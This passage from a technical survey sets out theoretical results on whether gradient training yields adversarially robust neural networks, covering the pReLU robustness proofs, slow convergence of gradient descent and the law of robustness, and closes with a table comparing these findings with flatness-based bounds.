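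That paper proved the robustness of constructed networks and conjectured that training finds them. Li and colleagues proved the ReLU part of the conjecture, that training finds the averaging network. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved the pReLU part for p > 2. Starting from small weights, gradient flow first turns each neuron's weight vector towards a cluster centre and then lengthens it. The resulting network withstands perturbations of size close to 0.71, even though it is trained without adversarial examples.

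The proof requires squared loss, tight clusters and initial weights that are clearly closer to one centre than to the others. Random initial weights in high dimensions do not meet the last condition, but training from them reached the same solution in experiments. Large initial weights gave less robust networks.

The choice of activation has to suit the data. In Min and Vidal's 2025 paper, a two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer network, a tanh network and logistic regression, all trained on 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, fell well short of the best possible robustness, while pReLU with p = 3 came close. In the 2024 paper, on the less artificial task of telling odd from even MNIST digits, robust accuracy rose with p, and accuracy on unaltered digits improved slightly. The neurons did not learn individual digits in that task, so the theorem only partly explains the gain in robustness.

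### How long training takes to become robust

Even when gradient descent converges to the most robust solution, it may not get close in a realistic time. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) study a network with one input and two ReLU neurons, trained on two examples, x = −1 with label −1 and x = 1 with label +1. The most robust decision boundary is at zero, at distance 1 from both examples. Gradient descent with exponential loss converges to it, but for almost all initial weights the boundary's distance from zero after t steps shrinks only like 1/ln t.

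The boundary lies at

x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂),

where w₁ and w₂ are the neurons' weights and b₁ and b₂ their biases. The numerator approaches a constant set by the initial weights, and the denominator grows like ln t. With initial weights of 3 and −1, zero biases and a step size of 0.05, the numerator approaches 1 and the denominator is eventually about 2 + ln(0.05t).

In this example, the biases start at zero, so the boundary also starts at zero, which is the best position. Training first pushes the boundary towards one of the examples, and its distance to the nearer example falls from 1 to about 0.86. That distance recovers to 0.90 after about 60,000 steps, but reaching 0.99 would take roughly 10⁴⁴ steps.

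The loss gradient does not reflect this. Over those 60,000 steps, its mean squared length at the two examples falls from about 0.08 to 0.000003, although the boundary ends up closer to one of them than it was at the start. Almost all of the fall comes from the classifier's growing confidence.

Smorodinsky and colleagues call the rate prohibitively slow and argue, without proving it, that larger networks are unlikely to avoid it, since they can contain such pairs of neurons. The slow rate has only a modest practical effect in their example, where the network keeps at least 86% of the best possible distance throughout. The result matters more for the other theorems about gradient flow, which describe a limit that real training may approach very slowly.

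### The law of robustness

The size of a network can also rule out robustness, whatever the training method. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that fitting noisy labels with a smooth function takes many more parameters than fitting them at all. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, a model with P parameters that fits n examples with d inputs more closely than the label noise warrants has a Lipschitz constant of at least

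L ≈ √(nd/P).

The result assumes that the labels contain some noise, that the model's output changes smoothly with its parameters, and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) defines isoperimetry to mean that any function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its average by t or more with probability at most 2exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where d is the input dimension and c is a constant. When d is large, smooth functions are therefore nearly constant on most of the data.

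The formula follows from a counting argument, given here for random labels of zero or one and with constants omitted. By isoperimetry, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L must take at least one of the two values on no more than about exp(−d/L²) of the inputs. For the function to match n random labels, about n/2 of the inputs must fall in this rare set, which has a probability of about exp(−nd/L²). A model with P parameters can represent about exp(P) meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if P is at least nd/L². Solving for L gives the formula.

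CIFAR-10 has 50,000 examples with 3,072 inputs each. If the pictures are scaled so that a typical one has length 1, the formula gives L ≈ 55 for a model with as many parameters as examples. L falls to about 3.7 at 11 million parameters and to 1 at about 154 million. These figures only illustrate the formula, because real pictures vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels.

The law sets a minimum for the function's steepest slope anywhere, so gradients at the training examples can still be tiny if the function is steep between them. It also sets no minimum for gradients at hidden layers, because the early layers can provide the required steepness.

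A large network is not guaranteed to be robust either. Frei and colleagues' theorem holds at any width, so gradient flow can produce a fragile network even when the network has more than enough parameters to be robust.

### How the theorems fit with the flatness arguments

Ma and Ying's bounds imply that stable training keeps gradients small, while Frei and colleagues prove that training produces a network that is not adversarially robust. The table shows how much their assumptions differ.

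| Result | Training | Network | Data | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Ying | SGD with finite steps, at a stable minimum | Deep, one output | Fitted exactly | Small output gradients near training examples |
| Frei and colleagues | Gradient flow, in the limit | Two-layer ReLU | Nearly perpendicular clusters | Fragile |
| Li and colleagues | Gradient descent with tiny steps | Two-layer ReLU, second layer fixed | Perpendicular clusters | Fragile |
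| Min and Vidal (2025) | Gradient flow from small weights | Two-layer pReLU, p > 2 | Tight perpendicular clusters | Nearly as robust as possible |
| Smorodinsky and colleagues | Gradient descent with fixed steps | Two ReLU neurons | Two points | Robust in the limit, but very slowly |
| Bubeck and Sellke | Any | Any smooth family | Noisy labels | Steep somewhere if the model is too small |

Finite step sizes and batch noise push training towards flat minima. Gradient flow has neither, and its stability limit of 2/η is infinite. Li and colleagues use finite steps, but their learning rate is at most of order 1/d², so the limit is at least of order d². The Hessian trace in their network stays around d or below, so the stability limit never constrains training.

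Averaging can still occur with larger steps and noisy batches. In a 2024 experiment by Min and Vidal, SGD with a step size of 0.2 and batches of 100 led ReLU neurons to the class averages. However, that run started from extremely small weights, and systematically comparing learning rates would be a better test.

Flatness bounds limit the gradient's absolute size, while these theorems compare a network's robustness with that of the best possible network for the same data. For example, with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions whose centres have length √3,072 ≈ 55, an averaging network that outputs 1 at a positive centre has a gradient of length at most √(10/3,072) ≈ 0.057. That would satisfy many flatness bounds, yet shifting the input by about 17.5 changes the predicted label, whereas a robust network could withstand a shift of about 39.

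The theorems are relevant to Peng and colleagues' claim about hidden features mainly as evidence about the step from features to inputs. A two-layer network has only a linear map above its hidden layer, so results about it don't establish whether several nonlinear layers learn to tolerate shifting features. But in Vardi and colleagues' example, the first layer alone determines whether the network is robust. Their two networks have identical maps above the hidden layer, yet the perturbations needed to change the networks' labels differ in size by a factor of at least 35.
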